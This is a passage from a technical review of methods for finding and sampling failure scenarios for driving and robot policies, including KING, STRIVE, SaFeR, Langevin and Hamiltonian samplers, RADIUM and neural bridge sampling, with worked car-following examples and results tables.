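The other terms keep the traffic plausible. D is the smallest distance between any two adversaries during the rollout, so the second term pushes them apart until D reaches the safety margin τ. G rises smoothly as adversaries approach areas where they can't drive. The weights λ and γ set the strength of the two penalties. Penalties discourage bad behavior but don't prevent it, so the method also counts a search as failed if any adversary leaves the road or hits another adversary.

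CARLA supplies the maps, but the bicycle model is a simpler surrogate for its vehicle physics, so the tester still has to check each crash in the full simulator.

### KING against black-box search

Hanselmann and colleagues tested AIM-BEV, a policy that receives a map-like view of the road from above and was trained to imitate a rule-based expert. They chose 80 routes from four CARLA towns and ran each with one, two and four adversaries, for 240 searches per method. Each search was limited to 180 seconds on one graphics card. The table gives the share of searches that produced a valid crash, the computing time each method needed to find crashes in half the scenarios, and the average time per iteration.

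| Method | Crashes, overall | Crashes, 1 adversary | Crashes, 4 adversaries | Time to half, 1 adversary | Time to half, 4 adversaries | Time per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 66.7% | 62.5% | 68.8% | 9.25 s | 15.22 s | 1.38 s |
| Bayesian optimization | 65.0% | 63.8% | 63.8% | 11.88 s | 22.12 s | 1.73 s |
| SimBA (greedy random search) | 64.2% | 60.0% | 61.3% | 14.14 s | 19.68 s | 1.38 s |
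| CMA-ES (evolutionary) | 68.3% | 67.5% | 62.5% | 9.34 s | 9.39 s | 1.40 s |
| Bandit-TD (estimated gradients) | 29.6% | 37.5% | 21.3% | Not reached | Not reached | 4.43 s |
| KING, direct and indirect paths | 75.8% | 78.8% | 76.3% | 19.33 s | 14.67 s | 3.27 s |
| KING, direct path only | 82.5% | 86.3% | 78.8% | 9.98 s | 6.40 s | 1.90 s |

KING found crashes in 198 of the 240 searches, compared with 164 for CMA-ES, the best black-box method. The 20% higher success rate given in the paper's abstract is a relative gain. The absolute difference is 14 percentage points.

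Gradients didn't help much with the easiest crashes. With one adversary, random search reached the halfway mark slightly sooner than KING, probably because many of these scenarios need only a small change and a random guess takes less time than a gradient step. But random search ended at 62.5% and KING at 86.3%. With four adversaries, KING was also clearly faster to the halfway mark. More cars give a black-box method more ways to cause a crash, but a random change to four cars will often break the rules by sending one of them off the road or into another.

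Bandit-TD did worst even though it also follows gradients. It estimates them from rollout outcomes, so it has the same difficulty with large numbers of parameters that the first section describes.

### Why the cheaper gradient won

The full gradient is more accurate than KING's direct-path gradient, yet it found fewer crashes. Hanselmann and colleagues attribute this to computing time. Differentiating the renderer and the policy network is slow, so in 180 seconds a search could take about 55 steps with the full gradient, compared with about 95 with the direct-path gradient.

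The evidence for this ranking is modest. The two versions differed by 16 crashes in 240 searches, and by only 2 in 80 with four adversaries. Comparing them after equal numbers of steps would show whether the full gradient also makes less progress per step.

The direct path should do worse against a policy that reacts strongly to other cars, as Hanselmann and colleagues also suspect. The two-car example shows how it can miss a crash altogether. Make the policy three times as reactive, with k = 1.5, and let the lead car slow down by d₁, d₂ and d₃ in the three seconds. The final gap is then

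10 + 0.5d₁ − d₂ − d₃

Suppose the lead car's speed must stay within 4 m/s of its original 10 m/s. The direct path gives a derivative of −1 for all three slowdowns, so the search slows the lead car to 6 m/s throughout. The policy brakes in time, and the gap never falls below two metres. The full gradient has the opposite sign for the first second, so the search speeds the lead car up to 14 m/s in that second and then slows it to 6 m/s. The initial speedup draws the ego car up to 16 m/s, and the cars touch at the end of the third second.

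A tester can start with the direct path and switch to the full gradient for the scenarios that remain safe. If the full gradient isn't available, a black-box search is a useful second check on those scenarios.

The direct path also works when the renderer is not differentiable. Hanselmann and colleagues used it against TransFuser, a policy that drives from CARLA's camera images and laser scans, with four adversaries per scenario. TransFuser crashed in at least 80% of these scenarios. It had crashed on only 17.5% of a set of hand-designed intersection routes with dense traffic.

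### Deciding whether a crash was avoidable

To find out which crashes a better driver could have avoided, Hanselmann and colleagues had the rule-based expert drive the ego car while they replayed the adversaries' motion. For both policies, the expert found no safe alternative in about 20% of the scenarios. The remaining crashes included cut-ins, head-on collisions, merges and side impacts at intersections.

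This test can be wrong in both directions. The rule-based expert may crash where a different maneuver would have worked, and the tester then discards a real failure. The expert also has privileged information that lets it forecast the adversaries' motion accurately. It may therefore avoid a car whose sudden turn no ordinary driver could have foreseen, and the tester then blames the policy for a crash that was practically unavoidable.

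Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, allow for reaction time when checking whether a crash is avoidable. They hold the attacker's motion fixed and search for an escape path for the ego car that stays on the road, avoids other vehicles and respects the car's physical limits. They reject the scenario if no path clears the attacker by four metres after a one-second delay, which removed 15% of their attacks. Four metres is a cautious margin, so some rejected crashes may have been avoidable with a narrower one.

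The shares of unavoidable crashes from different studies therefore aren't directly comparable. A tester should report the share along with the reaction time, the clearance and the information available to the substitute driver. The rejected scenarios are also worth keeping for review, because a solver may miss a way to avoid the crash.

### Retraining as a test of the failures

If the crashes reveal real weaknesses, training on them should make the policy safer in other situations. Hanselmann and colleagues collected about 300 solvable crashes, held out a fifth of them, and trained AIM-BEV on the expert's driving in the rest. As a control, they trained another version on more of the original data, without any of the crashes.

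| Additional training data | Collisions, held-out KING scenarios | Collisions, hand-designed intersections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% |
| Ordinary driving | 57.1% | 19.5% |
| Found crashes | 28.6% | 6.1% |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% |

In the control, ordinary data alone accounted for 43 of the 71 points in the drop from 100% to 28.6%, so the crash data did not cause the whole drop. The adversaries in the held-out scenarios follow fixed paths that the search had tuned to one version of the policy. If a retrained policy arrives at the junction half a second later, the adversary may miss it.

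The intersection results are more convincing, because the search did not produce those scenarios. Ordinary data did not reduce collisions there, while the crashes found by the search reduced them by more than half. Training on crashes alone gave the fewest collisions, but the policy completed less of its routes (91.9%, compared with 94.4% for the mixed data).

### When the score pulls cars the wrong way

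*ReGentS* (Yin, Khayatan and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt KING in Waymax using recorded traffic with up to 32 road users per scenario. KING caused crashes in only 49% of these scenarios, compared with about 80% of the synthetic CARLA scenarios. The paper's own version of the method reached 60%. The policy was a weak driver that collided in 25.5% of the unmodified recordings, so the 49% and 60% cover only the roughly 150 of 200 scenarios it drove safely before the search.

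They trace several of the problems to the distance score, which can favor the wrong adversary because it averages over the whole rollout. A car that follows the ego car at eight metres for 20 seconds has an average distance of eight metres. A car that crosses an intersection, misses the ego car by half a metre and drives away may average 30 metres. The score favors the first car, although the second is much closer to causing a crash. A selected car tends to stay selected, since each step of the search brings it closer. In one of their examples, the search kept working on a stopped car while another car was turning across the ego car's path.

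Steering causes a less obvious problem. Suppose an adversary starts r metres from the point where the ego car will be, at an angle α from the ego car's heading, and drives l metres in a direction ψ. Its final distance D satisfies

D² = r² + l² + 2rl cos(ψ − α)

If ψ is greater than α, increasing ψ reduces the distance. With r = 10, l = 5, α = 2° and ψ = 5°, the final distance is 15.0 metres. Increasing ψ to 30° reduces it to 14.6 metres, because the adversary makes less forward progress. The gradient therefore steers an adversary in front of the ego car away from its path, and the effect gets stronger as the angle grows. Braking to a stop would have brought the adversary within 10 metres. Yin and colleagues saw adversaries swing left and right in front of the ego car when they only needed to slow down.

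When the adversary is behind the ego car, the gradient moves it toward a rear-end collision, which the ego car often can't prevent. *ReGentS* excludes cars that spend most of the scenario in a 45-degree zone behind the ego car, as well as stationary cars. It also cancels steering updates for cars in front of the ego car that are drifting away.

An exact gradient doesn't solve these problems. Yin and colleagues differentiated the cost through the entire rollout in Waymax, but that cost still favored the wrong behavior. Another drawback is that their exclusions prevent a parked car that suddenly pulls out from being the adversary.

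### Searching a learned traffic model

Penalties that keep cars on the road don't make them drive like people. STRIVE, introduced in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2022), searches for crashes using a neural network trained on recorded traffic. The network represents each car's future motion as a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and a decoder turns these vectors into trajectories. The search adjusts the vectors and penalizes values that are unlikely under the model.

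The penalty is weaker for the car most likely to cause the crash, because the recordings contained no collisions and a strong penalty would have prevented crashes. STRIVE also replaces KING's choice of a single closest car with weights over all cars and time steps. A car two metres from the ego car gets about 20 times the weight of one five metres away. This lets the search focus on one dangerous moment without permanently ignoring the other cars.

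STRIVE treats the planner, which chooses the ego car's path, as a black box. At each step, the real planner drives through the current scenario, and the traffic model adjusts a latent vector for the ego car until its output imitates the planner's path. The collision gradient then passes through this imitation. For a rule-based planner, the imitation ended an average of 1.23 metres from the real path, less than a third of a car length.

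Rempe and colleagues started with fewer than 500 promising scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of recorded urban driving. The rule-based planner collided in 1.2% of the original scenes and 27.4% of the modified ones. A second search, which adjusted the ego car's path to avoid the crash, found a solution for 86.8% of the collisions. Many of the collisions for which it found no solution involved another car hitting the ego car from behind.

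They also tried optimizing a bicycle model directly, as KING does, but against an ego car that replayed its recorded path. Among scenarios where both methods caused a crash, the learned model's adversaries accelerated about half as hard and left the drivable area less often (10.8% versus 16.5%). The solution search succeeded for 83.5% of the learned model's crashes and 73.4% of the bicycle model's.

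Rempe and colleagues did not run this comparison with the reactive planner. Without the imitation, they had to estimate gradients by changing parameters one at a time, which was about 40 times slower and took several hours per scenario. The factor of 40 overstates the general advantage of gradient access, because stopping the gradient at the planner, as KING does, would also have avoided the slowdown, and CMA-ES needs far fewer rollouts than one per parameter.

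Many head-on and rear collisions happened under every planner setting the team tried, because the planner could not leave its lane. Retuning the planner on the crashes found by the search reduced the collision rate in held-out difficult scenes from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it in ordinary scenes from 4.6% to 6.0%. Adding a separate set of parameters for dangerous situations brought the rate in ordinary scenes back to 4.6%, and the rate in difficult scenes was 54.3%.

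### A surrogate built from the policy itself

Seyam and colleagues apply gradient search to policies that drive from camera images. Their video generator takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics card to render one 5.4-second scene, so rendering at every search step is impractical. They instead build a surrogate from a frozen copy of the part of the policy that plans the car's path. A small new network feeds this copy the true positions of the road and other vehicles in place of features from the camera images. The gradient can then pass through the policy's reactions without passing through the images.

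Each search adjusts one attacking car's acceleration and steering over 40 steps. A single search tends to keep finding the same kind of crash, so the team sorts attacks into a grid of 25 cells by angle of approach and by when the two cars reach the meeting point. They run up to 60 searches per scene to fill the cells, then keep the attack that comes closest to the ego car. Finding 50 attacks on one policy took about 30 hours on a graphics card. They estimate that a gradient-free search with the real policy would take about 4,300 hours, almost all of it spent on rendering. A gradient-free search on the same surrogate would also avoid rendering, but they did not run one.

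The real policies did not always fail where the surrogates did. After rendering, SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26 of 50. On ordinary recorded data, the surrogates predicted only 57% and 54% of the real policies' collisions. Counting surrogate crashes as real ones would therefore overstate the number of failures in the attack scenes, and relying on the surrogates' safe results would miss many other failures.

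The surrogate receives the true positions of other cars, so it also can't be used to find cases where the policy failed to detect one. Seyam and colleagues accept this limitation because both policies had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of their collisions on NeuroNCAP, a separate closed-loop benchmark. That figure covers only NeuroNCAP's scenarios, and the mix of failures could be different on a foggy night.

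Training on the 50 scenes reduced the NeuroNCAP collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. Training on 50 hand-scripted dangerous scenes reduced it to 17.9% for SparseDrive and 34.3% for DiffusionDrive. DiffusionDrive still collided in 30.8% of cases after training on the attacks found against SparseDrive, so many of the useful failures were specific to one policy.

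Seyam and colleagues conclude that the gradients contain information about each policy's weaknesses. That may be true, but the result doesn't isolate the gradients' effect. The surrogate also predicts where its own policy will drive, so even a direct-path search would aim at different points for different policies. A run with the gradient stopped at the planning network would distinguish between the two explanations.

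According to *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a score based only on collisions has further problems. A generator may exploit quirks of the simulator or settle on a few easy types of crash. Two crashes with the same score can have different causes, such as noticing a car too late or steering unstably. The grid of attacks addresses the lack of variety, but the tester still has to work out the cause of each crash.

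### Comparison with diffusion, token and reinforcement-learning methods

Newer scenario generators often take a model that produces realistic traffic and steer it toward collisions. Several studies include a gradient-based baseline. *LD-Scene* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into traffic in a series of small steps. A language model translates the tester's request, such as "cut in ahead of the ego car," into a loss function. The table compares LD-Scene with STRIVE and with the team's own version of AdvSim, which optimizes one adversary's acceleration. All three attacked a rule-based planner.

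| | AdvSim | STRIVE | LD-Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary hits ego car | 24.7% | 22.7% | 40.8% |
| Adversary leaves the road | 15.6% | 18.9% | 12.5% |
| Adversary hits another car | 0.6% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| Average time | 338 s | 610 s | 229 s |

LD-Scene caused the most crashes in the least time, though its adversaries hit bystanders about five times as often as STRIVE's. It still uses gradients. At each denoising step, it decodes the traffic and shifts it along the gradient of the loss. Without guidance, only 1.3% of scenarios ended in the intended crash, and adding the collision loss alone raised that to 39.7%. The result favors combining gradients with a better traffic model over abandoning gradients.

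Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, do without gradients during the search. Their traffic model offers a list of possible accelerations and turns, and every half second the method considers the 20 most likely. It picks the one that brings the adversary closest to the ego car, as long as the ego car could still escape. To judge this, a second network estimates

V(s) = min over driving policies of [max over future times of h]

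where h is −1 when the cars are a safe distance apart and 16 when they are too close. If V(s) is zero or less, some way of driving avoids the crash. The team trained this network on 300,000 simulated interactions.

SaFeR was compared with four other methods in Waymax, using 1,000 scenarios from each of two datasets. The collision rate is measured with an ego car that replays its recorded path. The solution rate is the share of scenarios that a reactive planner handled safely.

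| Method | Collisions, Waymo data | Solved, Waymo data | Collisions, nuPlan data | Solved, nuPlan data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGentS (gradient search) | 73.3% | 51.0% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| FREA (feasibility-guided) | 53.6% | 71.9% | 59.0% | 69.1% |
| SAFE-SIM (diffusion) | 61.6% | 54.9% | 74.9% | 61.5% |
| ADV-BMT (reverse generation) | 91.5% | 32.4% | 87.7% | 31.0% |
| SaFeR | 76.1% | 86.5% | 75.7% | 80.1% |

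SaFeR beat gradient search on both measures, but most of its advantage in solvability seems to come from the escape check. When Cui and colleagues removed that check, SaFeR caused collisions in 82.7% of the Waymo scenarios and its solution rate fell to 52.7%, close to that of gradient search. A tester could add the same network to a gradient search as a penalty, but the study does not include that combination.

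The comparison is of little use for judging how well failures can be found in a reactive policy, because collisions are counted while the ego car replays a recording. A high solution rate also means that the reactive planner rarely crashed. This is good evidence that the scenarios are solvable, but someone testing that planner would want the scenarios it failed.

Another approach uses reinforcement learning to train the adversary as a policy that causes crashes. This adversary can react to the ego car during the rollout, whereas KING produces a fixed sequence of actions. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compares such an adversary with the cross-entropy method, a black-box search that repeatedly samples near its best results. The paper tests adaptive cruise control with automated lane changes and averages the results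 over four runs of 1,000 samples each.

Black-box search found more failures than reinforcement learning on a single-lane road (528 to 104) but fewer on a multi-lane highway (118 to 155). Each simulation took 2.2 seconds with black-box search and 7.2 with reinforcement learning, so black-box search found about 2.5 times as many highway failures per second of simulation. The comparison had no gradient baseline, so it doesn't show how reinforcement learning ranks against KING or STRIVE.

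According to *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), an adversary trained by reinforcement learning is closely tied to the ego policy it trained against, and diffusion models are too slow to produce new scenarios continuously during training. None of these newer comparisons tests gradient and gradient-free searches with the same reactive policy, scenario parameters and computing time. KING's 2022 experiment does, and it remains the most direct evidence that simulator gradients help to find crashes.

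### Robot policies

Little work since 2024 has used gradients to search for failures in robot policies. The drone and grasping tests that Dawson and colleagues ran in *RADIUM* are still the broadest example.

Two recent methods use gradients to change how objects look. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) optimizes the surface texture of an object so that it misleads a camera-based robot policy from many viewpoints. A standard simulator renders most of the scene, and a differentiable renderer renders only the object. *Tex3D* (2026) does the same for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It uses MuJoCo for the background and weights critical moments in the task more heavily, since a texture has to keep working as the robot moves.

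*Tex3D* passes gradients through the renderer and the policy, both of which KING leaves out, to disrupt the policy's actions. A large change in an action doesn't always make the robot drop something, so the tester still has to run the whole task and check the result. These searches also vary only appearance, so they can't show whether the same policy would fail with a heavier object or a more slippery table.

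Other work on robots changes the physical conditions without following gradients through the physics. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) deforms objects in simulation to find shapes that a policy handles badly. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) trains an adversary to push a four-legged robot and disturb its sensor readings and commands. The adversary caused failures in a walking policy from a winning entry in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, and the failures carried over to the real robot.

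The unreliable contact gradients described earlier are a likely reason for the gap, since a search for a fall has to differentiate through every footstep. These gradients are least reliable over a long sequence of pushes with hundreds of parameters, where they would also save the most computation.

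## Sampling many failures and estimating how likely they are

A tester learns little about risk from searching for the worst crash, because that crash may almost never happen. In the two-car example, the lead car slows down by d metres per second, and the gap after three seconds is 10 − 2.5d metres. Suppose d is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (negative values mean that the lead car speeds up). A search for the smallest gap would increase d until the lead car stood still, at d = 10. The probability of a slowdown that large is about 10⁻²³. The cars touch at d = 4, and nine out of ten crashes have a d between 4 and 4.5.

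Searching for the most likely crash gives the tester only one scenario. A policy tested in scenarios with hundreds of parameters may fail in several unrelated ways, and a common kind of failure can consist of many scenarios that are each very unlikely. The tester needs a collection of failures in which each kind makes up about the same share as it would among failures in use.

Plain Monte Carlo sampling produces such a collection by drawing scenarios from the prior, the assumed probability distribution over scenario parameters, and keeping those that end in a failure. In the car example, the probability of a crash is about 3 in 100,000, so this takes about 32,000 runs per crash. The methods in this section try to get a similar collection with far fewer runs.

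### A density weighted toward failure

If p(φ) is the prior, the collection should follow the failure distribution

p(φ | failure) = p(φ) · 1[failure] / P(failure)

where 1[failure] equals 1 if the rollout fails and 0 otherwise. The samplers described below only compare the density of one scenario with that of another, so the unknown P(failure) cancels out. The indicator is a bigger problem because, like any yes-or-no score, it gives a sampler no direction to follow. The usual solution is to replace it with a factor that shrinks gradually as the rollout gets further from failure:

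log density = log p(φ) − w · max(0, gap) + constant

Dawson and colleagues use a density of this kind, with a general cost in place of the gap. In the car example, the log density is −d²/2 − w · max(0, 10 − 2.5d). Its slope in d is 2.5w − d while the cars are apart and −d once they touch. The first term, which comes from the prior, pulls the sampler toward ordinary driving, and the second, scaled by the weight w, pushes it toward a crash.

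| w | Most likely sample | Gap in that sample | Share of samples that crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | d = 0 | 10 m | 0.003% |
| 1 | d = 2.5 | 3.75 m | 3.2% |
| 2 | d = 4 | 0 m | 27% |
| 5 | d = 4 | 0 m | 67% |
| 10 | d = 4 | 0 m | 83% |

With w = 1, the most likely sample is a near miss with 3.75 metres to spare. At any w above 1.6, the most likely sample is exactly at the crash boundary, but at w = 2 almost three quarters of the samples are still safe. A tester who treated every sample as a failure would badly misjudge the policy, so the tester has to run each sample through the original yes-or-no test and count only the real crashes.

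The effect of the weight also depends on the units of the gap. With w = 1, it is a hundred times stronger in centimetres than in metres. A larger w gives more crashes per sample, but it also makes the slope change more abruptly at the boundary, which makes the density harder to sample.

Chakraborty, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Affine Invariant Langevin Dynamics for rare-event sampling*, penalize the squared distance to failure, divided by 2R. They prove that the softened density converges to the true failure distribution as R shrinks to zero. For any fixed R, however, the softened density in the car example peaks on the safe side, because a squared penalty is almost flat near the boundary. With R = 0.1, the most likely sample avoids a crash by 16 centimetres, and about half of the samples are crashes.

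### One step of a Langevin sampler

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) uses the gradient of this log density to move from one scenario to the next. Writing p̃ for the weighted density and ε for the step size, each step goes as follows:

1. Run the current scenario φ and compute the gradient of log p̃ there.
2. Propose a new scenario, φ′ = φ + ε ∇log p̃(φ) + η, where η is Gaussian noise with variance 2ε in each parameter.
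3. Run φ′ and compute its density and gradient.
4. Calculate the ratio r = p̃(φ′) q(φ | φ′) / [p̃(φ) q(φ′ | φ)], where q(b | a) = exp(−|b − a − ε ∇log p̃(a)|² / 4ε).
5. Move to φ′ with probability r, or with certainty if r is above 1. Otherwise stay at φ and record it again.

Without the noise, the sampler would climb to a single peak and stop. The noise keeps it moving, so over time it visits each region in proportion to its density. The two q terms measure how likely the sampler is to propose the move and its reverse. They correct for the gradient, which makes the sampler more likely to propose some moves than their reverses.

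In the car example with w = 2 and ε = 0.1, the slope at d = 0 is 5, so a sampler there drifts 0.5 toward a crash. If the noise adds 0.1, it proposes d = 0.6. The density there is about 17 times as high, but the reverse move is about one-fifteenth as likely as the forward one. The acceptance ratio is therefore 1.15, which is above 1, so the sampler accepts the move.

The last two steps protect the sampler against bad gradients. Suppose the sampler is at d = 3, where the true slope is 2, and a faulty backward pass returns 200. The sampler then proposes a scenario at about d = 23, in which the lead car reverses at 13 m/s. The rollout shows that this scenario has a density near zero, so the sampler rejects it and stays at d = 3, whereas a gradient search would have taken the step.

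The gradient affects only what the sampler proposes. The density comes from the rollout, so an inaccurate gradient doesn't change the distribution that the sampler approaches in the long run, as long as the backward pass always returns the same gradient for the same scenario. An inaccurate gradient can still distort a short run. If the gradient in the example had the wrong sign, the sampler at d = 0 would usually propose moves away from the crash. It would accept a move to −0.5 only about 0.5% of the time, so it would mostly stay where it is, and a tester with a limited budget might see no crashes.

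The share of accepted proposals is therefore worth monitoring. According to *Posterior sampling in the Age of Emulators* (2026), gradient-based samplers typically accept more than 65% of proposals, while 20% to 40% is best for traditional samplers. A much lower share from a gradient-based sampler suggests that its steps are too long or its gradients are poor.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) also uses the gradient but makes longer moves. It treats the scenario as a ball rolling on a surface whose height is the negative log density. The sampler gives the ball a random push, simulates its motion for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the endpoint. Each small step requires another rollout and backward sweep, but the sampler can cross a wide region in one move instead of taking a random walk through it.

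### Failures on both sides of a safe region

A sampler can produce hundreds of crashes and still miss half of the possible failures. If the two cars also crash when d falls below −4, the gap becomes 10 − 2.5|d|. With w = 2, the density at d = 0 is about six millionths of the density at either crash boundary, so a sampler that starts on the positive side will rarely cross to the negative side.

Tempering makes the crossing easier by starting with a small weight and raising it gradually. With w = 0.5, the density at d = 0 is about 20 times as high as at the boundaries, so samplers move freely between the two sides. As w grows, each sampler settles on the side it is already on. Dawson and colleagues multiply the failure term by τ = 1 − exp(−5i/N) in round i of N, which reaches 0.39 after a tenth of the rounds and 0.92 after half.

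Another remedy is to run many samplers, or chains, from different starting points. Both remedies help find several kinds of failure, but they don't guarantee the right proportions. If eight of ten chains begin near a rare kind of failure and never leave, 80% of the collected failures will be of that kind.

### Hamiltonian sampling on three control tasks

*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) used HMC to sample failures in three simulations that were differentiable end to end, including the controller.

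In the first, a neural network balances a pendulum while random torques push it. In the second, a car with a rule-based controller approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and the sampler varies the pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors. In the third, a neural network lands a spacecraft using noisy measurements, and a landing faster than 6 m/s counts as a failure. The comparison methods were plain sampling and particle Gibbs, a sampler that uses no gradients.

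| | Pendulum | Car and pedestrian | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples that fail, HMC | 98% | 78% | 16% |
| Samples that fail, particle Gibbs | 0.02% | 17% | 0.024% |
| Samples that fail, plain sampling | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.003% |
| Total time, HMC | 22 min | 40 min | 375 min |
| Total time, particle Gibbs | 27 min | 40 min | 810 min |
| Total time, plain sampling | 2 min | 3 min | 13 min |

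HMC took 11 to 29 times as long as plain sampling for the same number of samples but produced far more failures. On the pendulum, that works out to about 7 failures per second for HMC and 0.25 for plain sampling. Delecki and colleagues report only a five- to tenfold advantage over the other methods, which doesn't match their own failure rates and running times. Successive samples from one chain resemble each other, so 1,000 HMC failures contain less information than 1,000 independent ones.

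In the crosswalk task, the other methods found only collisions caused by sensor noise, while HMC also found collisions in which the pedestrian changed course. In some of these, the car had stopped and the pedestrian walked into it. In the most likely lander failure, the noise first makes the craft seem slightly too low and then, at a critical moment, too high, so the controller doesn't increase thrust in time. To find this sequence, a search has to account for how early measurements affect the controller's later estimates, which the gradient does automatically.

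It's less clear that HMC found failures in the right proportions. In the pendulum task, falls in one direction had an average log-likelihood of −17.4 under the prior, and falls in the other averaged −28.1. HMC's failures averaged −24.7 overall, so about two thirds of them were in the less likely direction. Failures from plain sampling, which follow the true distribution by construction, averaged −18.4. The difference is weak evidence because plain sampling found only about 30 failures, but we would expect it if HMC's ten chains stayed close to where they started.

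For the lander, which had several isolated kinds of failure, the team used a separate black-box optimizer to choose starting points before running 30 chains. The gradient-based sampling still depended on a gradient-free search to find regions worth sampling.

### RADIUM: predicting failures while repairing the policy

Retraining a policy on a set of failures soon makes the set out of date, because the new policy fails in different places. RADIUM, the method of Dawson and colleagues, alternates between updating policies and searching for failures. It keeps a small group of candidate policies and a small group of failure scenarios. In each round, it raises the tempering weight, samples new policies that stay close to the original but do well on the current failures, and then samples new failures of those policies.

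The method can use MALA or random-walk Metropolis, a gradient-free sampler. The two make a good comparison because MALA becomes random-walk Metropolis when the gradient is zero. Dawson and colleagues ran both in 12 simulated environments, with the same number of samples and four random seeds. They measured how often the repaired policies failed in 1,000 scenarios drawn from the prior.

Six environments had no camera: two sizes each of a search for hidden robots, a drone formation in wind, and a power grid with damaged lines. In these environments, the gradient-based methods converged faster than the gradient-free ones and produced designs with lower failure rates and costs. Across the study, using gradients reduced costs by up to a factor of ten and the number of iterations by up to half.

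The other six involved driving, flying a drone or grasping an object from camera images. Plain gradient attacks did no better than black-box search on these tasks. Both versions of RADIUM achieved low failure rates, and the gradient-based one was better on some tasks. Dawson and colleagues credit the accept-or-reject step, which lets the sampler reject the large jumps that poor rendering gradients produce.

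These results are less favorable to gradients in policy testing than they first appear. In the six environments without cameras, the repairs were to planned trajectories or generator settings, not to a neural network. Gradients helped least in the environments with learned policies. Differentiation also more than doubles rollout time in the driving and drone tasks, so even halving the number of iterations would not have saved time there.

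The comparison also isn't perfectly matched. Only the gradient-based version included a quenching phase, a term that usually means turning off the random noise so that a search can settle. The main measure was the quality of the repaired policy, which is only indirect evidence of the quality of the failures. RADIUM kept just five or ten failures at a time, which can be enough to improve a policy but is far too few to describe how its failures are distributed.

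### What the convergence theorem requires

Samplers with an accept-or-reject step converge to the right distribution under weak conditions if they run forever. Dawson and colleagues also prove a theorem about how long MALA takes. It has two main conditions:

- The gradient of the cost must change gradually. If two scenarios are a distance x apart, their gradients may differ by at most L times x.
- The prior must fall off quickly enough. Outside some central region, its log density must curve downward at a rate of at least m, and m must be larger than L.

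MALA then gets within a distance δ of the target distribution in a number of steps that grows roughly as n² ln(1/δ), where n is the number of parameters.

A standard normal prior has m = 1, so the theorem applies only if L is below 1. Rigid contact breaks the first condition, as Dawson and colleagues acknowledge. Its abrupt forces can make the gradient of the cost jump between two almost identical scenarios, which no finite L permits. Simulating softer contact would restore the condition, but the failures found might not occur with realistic contact.

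Even where its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees little for a run of ordinary length. The drone formation task has 1,280 scenario parameters, so n² is about 1.6 million, while each sampler took about 2,500 steps. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so the sampler may well converge sooner, but the tester needs other evidence of that. One simple check is to start several chains in very different scenarios and see whether they end up with the same mix of failures.

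### From samples to a probability

Suppose a tester has a perfect set of samples from the weighted density. It still doesn't reveal how likely a crash is. In the car example with w = 2, the share of samples that crash is 26.5%, but that number describes the sampler, not the car. To recover the probability, the tester also needs Z, the average of exp(−w · max(0, gap)) over the prior:

P(crash) = Z × share of crashes = 0.000119 × 0.265 = 0.0000317

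Estimating Z from the same samples is unreliable. The estimate uses the fact that 1/Z is the average of exp(w · max(0, gap)) over the samples. The correct average is about 8,400, but 84% of it comes from samples with d below 1, which make up only one sample in 6,800. Most sets of a few hundred samples contain none of these and give an estimate of Z that is many times too high. Chakraborty and colleagues observed this instability in their experiments and used importance sampling instead. They fit a simple distribution to the samples, draw new scenarios from it, and correct for the difference.

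For example, the tester can draw d from a normal distribution centered at 4 instead of 0. Half of the runs then crash. The tester weights each crash by p(d)/q(d), the density of d under the prior divided by its density under the new distribution. The tester then needs about 450 runs to estimate the crash probability with a typical error of 10%, compared with about 3.2 million for plain sampling.

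Chakraborty and colleagues used this approach to estimate a failure probability of about 7 in 10 billion in a two-parameter problem where 100 million plain samples contained no failures. Samplers with and without gradients both worked, but the convergence proof covers only the gradient-based version.

Importance sampling can also be badly wrong even when its estimated error is small. If the cars also crash below d = −4, the distribution centered at 4 will almost never sample those crashes. The estimate will then be half the true probability, but its estimated error will still be about 10%. An accurate estimate therefore requires finding every important kind of failure first.

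### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, avoid a single large jump from the prior to the failures. They raise the weight in stages and estimate how much Z shrinks at each one. For the car example, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | Factor |
|---|---|
| w from 0 to 0.25 | 0.100 |
| w from 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.147 |
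| w from 0.5 to 1 | 0.068 |
| w from 1 to 2 | 0.120 |
| Share of crashes at w = 2 | 0.265 |

Multiplying the factors gives the crash probability, about 0.00003. None of the factors is very small, so a modest number of runs is enough to estimate each one. The method chooses the stages automatically. At each stage, it copies the more dangerous scenarios, drops some of the safer ones, and moves the copies around with HMC. A neural network also learns to transform the samples at each stage into a standard normal distribution. This "warping" gives HMC a simpler distribution to explore and makes neighboring stages overlap more.

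Sinha and colleagues compared four methods with the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulations per estimate. Multilevel splitting also works in stages but uses no gradients from the simulator. The table shows the typical relative error over ten trials, calculated from the mean-square errors in the paper. The values for the racing policies exclude any bias.

| Task | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Bridge sampling, no warping | Neural bridge sampling |
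|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter test function | 3.6 in a million | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
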